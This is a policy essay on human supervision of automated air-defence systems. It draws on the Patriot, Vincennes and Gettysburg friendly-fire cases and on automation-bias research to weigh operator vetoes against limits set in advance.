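Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined how much control operators of existing air defences really have. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 systems that at least sixty states have used. Eleven are short-range weapons such as the Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area and six are mainly for ballistic missiles. They traced each system's upgrades and, where they could find figures, recorded how quickly it responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once.

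Five of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The longer-range Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate about a target and, if necessary, abort the attack in six seconds.

Bode and Watts mainly found that the operator's role shrank gradually. Each software upgrade automated a little more of the work, until people who had once controlled the weapon mostly watched it. They call the remaining job minimal but "impossibly complex". The operator has little to do while the system works normally, but has to recognise the rare case in which it is wrong, without practice at the task or a clear idea of how the software reached its answer. Operators can be bored for hours and then receive far too much information at once.

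Bode and Watts also argue that this practice has set a standard that nobody openly chose. Many states and campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control" over every use of force, a phrase with no agreed definition, but armed forces have come to treat a person at a screen as sufficient. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. Bode and Watts want the law to require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, to know what is happening around it, and to be able to question its choices as well as abort them.

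Bode and Watts's evidence for the gradual change comes from public documents, which seldom reveal what crews do. They also studied four systems in depth because those systems had shot down the wrong aircraft, so their cases can't show how often supervision succeeds. Two years later, in his evidence to the British parliamentary inquiry, Watts wrote more cautiously that operators "appear" to have found control difficult "in certain situations", a claim the evidence supports well.

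### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Of the four systems, the Patriot offers the best test of a veto. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on the Patriot goes back more than 35 years. He thinks automatic fire suited Safeguard, but not a weapon that operates at lower altitudes, where tracks are more ambiguous.

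On 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the soldiers. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about and did not reply to the Patriot's signal. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

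A minute is long enough to stop a shot. But the soldiers had little reason to doubt their screen:

- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and a descending jet fitted it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked a full picture of the airspace and one set of identification codes.
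- The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only meant to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the reported target, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the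 pilot.

The standby setting prevented a launch until the officer cancelled it by accident. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F-18. If he is right, the people who could have aborted the missile still thought they were stopping an attack.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. None of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged caused any damage. But two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The rate was high even though Patriots shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than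 4,000 for each enemy missile. The Board found that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

The Army had received warnings. Phillip Coyle, who oversaw tests of the Patriot from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that crews in those tests would have shot down friendly planes if they had used real missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Afterwards, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

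### When a person gives the order

The other three systems that Bode and Watts studied shot down airliners. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The ship's combat system, Aegis, showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told him it was descending towards the ship. They may have made this mistake because Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to an American plane that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change.

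The machine showed the correct altitude but the crew misread it, so this was nearly the opposite of trusting a machine too much. The frigate USS Sides received the same radar data over a data link. Its captain had the same four minutes to decide as the captain who fired, and correctly held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a warplane.

The two later cases are less clear. In 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle was apparently operating without its usual command and radar vehicles, and nobody has established how much of the process was automatic. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor system shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176. The crew had received warnings of cruise missiles, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar and could not reach their superiors for permission. Bode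 and Watts infer that the Tor was probably in manual mode, because its software was unlikely to classify an airliner as a cruise missile.

In several of these cases, the person was in the loop and still made the wrong decision. This weakens the case for requiring an operator's approval as well as the case for giving a supervisor a veto, because an operator who approves a target based on a false label misunderstands the situation as badly as a supervisor who lets the shot go ahead. The only advantage approval keeps is that the weapon doesn't fire if the person does nothing.

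### Gettysburg and Kuwait

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, but nobody died. The jet was returning to its carrier from a strike on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser mistook it for an incoming missile and launched two interceptors. Fine Day Radio's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that Gettysburg fired at two jets and hit one, after other ships in the group had spent hours defending themselves against Houthi missiles.

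In a statement quoted by Janes, the U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training with the carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* takes "backup" to mean that the crew challenge an assumption and insist on holding fire when a contact doesn't match what they know about friendly aircraft. Backup of this kind also gives colleagues a veto, which failed in this case. Gettysburg was poorly prepared as well, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and taken no part in planning the strike from which the jets were returning.

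In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which sounds like a ground-based system. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes reports that a single pilot fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

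American commanders did not confirm the fighter's role while they were investigating. In June, Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their own intrusion had caused the confusion, though they have an obvious motive for saying so (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire the missiles, the incident supports Emil Michael's point that people also shoot down the wrong aircraft, but it is not evidence about automatic ground defences.

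### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should prompt doubt. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Some participants received advice from a person or an AI system. The researchers described some of these advisers as highly competent and others as less so.

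The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and the adviser's described competence also affected how much people relied on the advice.

If air-defence crews behave the same way, a short introductory course could leave them at the level of knowledge where trust is highest. According to Bode and Watts, the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. However, the experiment tested members of the public, who already differed in how much they knew about AI. People who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways, so the results don't prove that more training would remove the bias.

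In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. People without the computer monitored the systems better. Those with it missed events it did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when it was contradicted by instruments that were always right.

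The small MIT experiment with simulated attack drones tested something closer to a veto. The people who had 30 seconds to stop the computer from firing destroyed more friendly targets. The evidence is weak, but a longer countdown may not be enough to make a veto work, because 30 seconds is already five times the response time of the fastest systems in Bode and Watts's catalogue.

Warning operators about automation bias will not necessarily help either, because they can also trust a machine too little. Hawley notes that a crew that distrusts its system during a heavy missile attack may interfere so much that missiles get through. Operators need to know in which situations the system tends to be wrong, and they can't learn that from general suspicion.

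### Control set in advance

A commander can also control the weapon before the attack by limiting where, when and at what it may fire. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has said that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control. Its reasons are that they work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Bode and Watts reply that such limits can fail, and that what the operator can do at the moment of firing is decisive.

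The accidents give some idea of what different limits would have achieved.

| Limit | What it might have prevented | What it leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow target type | The Tornado, if the software had looked only for missiles that Iraq was known to have | Misses attackers that don't fit the description |
| A protected corridor for returning aircraft | The Tornado, and perhaps the jet hit by Gettysburg | Doesn't protect aircraft that stray from it; an enemy may use it |
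| Confirmation by a second, different sensor | The F-18 in 2003, since the missile track was false | Takes time; both sensors may be wrong about a real object |
| Automatic mode only during an attack | Few of these accidents, which mostly happened during fighting or a high alert | Leaves the most confusing hours uncovered |
| Permission from a higher headquarters | Possibly both Patriot shootdowns | Too slow for many ballistic missiles |

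After the second shootdown, the US Air Force imposed the last of these limits on Patriot crews, who could no longer fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before crews can get permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after that. Such a limit would be a poor choice for a base under drone attack, because it prevents wrong shots by preventing almost all shots.

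Restricting automatic fire to periods of attack avoids the many false alarms of ordinary days, but it doesn't protect a helicopter that returns during a raid. The Tornado and the aircraft that the Gettysburg shot down were both returning from missions.

Keeping friendly aircraft away from the weapon prevents more wrong shots than a supervisor does. In the raid with ten helicopters, the classifier produced 0.2 wrong shots on average. A supervisor who stops 66 per cent of them reduces that to about 0.07. A corridor that keeps nine of the ten helicopters out of the laser's reach reduces it to 0.02, even without a supervisor. Using both would in theory leave about 0.007, or one wrong shot in roughly 145 such raids.

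That last figure is too optimistic, because it holds only if the supervisor can recognise the one remaining helicopter as well as any other. The helicopter outside the corridor is likely to have a damaged radio, a failed transponder or a pilot who never received the new route, which makes it the hardest for both the software and the supervisor to recognise as friendly. The Tornado's crew had followed the published procedures for their return. There was also a procedure for aircraft with failed identification equipment, but the crew couldn't use it because they didn't know about the fault.

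Limits also depend on what the people setting them know. A commander who doesn't know that aircraft are returning from a strike can't keep a corridor open for them, and the officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 did not realise what mode they were in. For a base laser, simple design changes could prevent some of these mistakes. The control panel can display the current mode in large letters, and the software can block the switch to automatic fire until someone has entered the friendly flights for the next hour.

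Hawley accepts highly automated defence against saturation attacks only if users treat the system as fallible and learn from experience when to trust it, crews get long practice with difficult cases, and developers test the system with real operators early enough to change the design. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script, and that crews still didn't stay in the job long enough to become experts.

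A supervisor is still useful if he is too slow to stop the first wrong shot. Software that has misidentified one helicopter as a drone may well misidentify the next, and he can switch off automatic fire before that happens. He may have half a minute to decide, instead of less than a second. He has to find out what the laser hit, but not why the software was wrong, so the base needs a radio link to its own pilots and a camera that keeps the wreck in view.

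To test its supervisors, the base can have instructors insert false targets into the display without warning during exercises, including friendly aircraft with failed transponders, and count how many of the wrong engagements the supervisors stop in time. Instructors should run the test at both the start and the end of a night shift, with more targets on the screen than the supervisors expect. The measured rate would replace the 66 per cent assumed here, and the test would also show whether supervisors have enough time to use the stop button.
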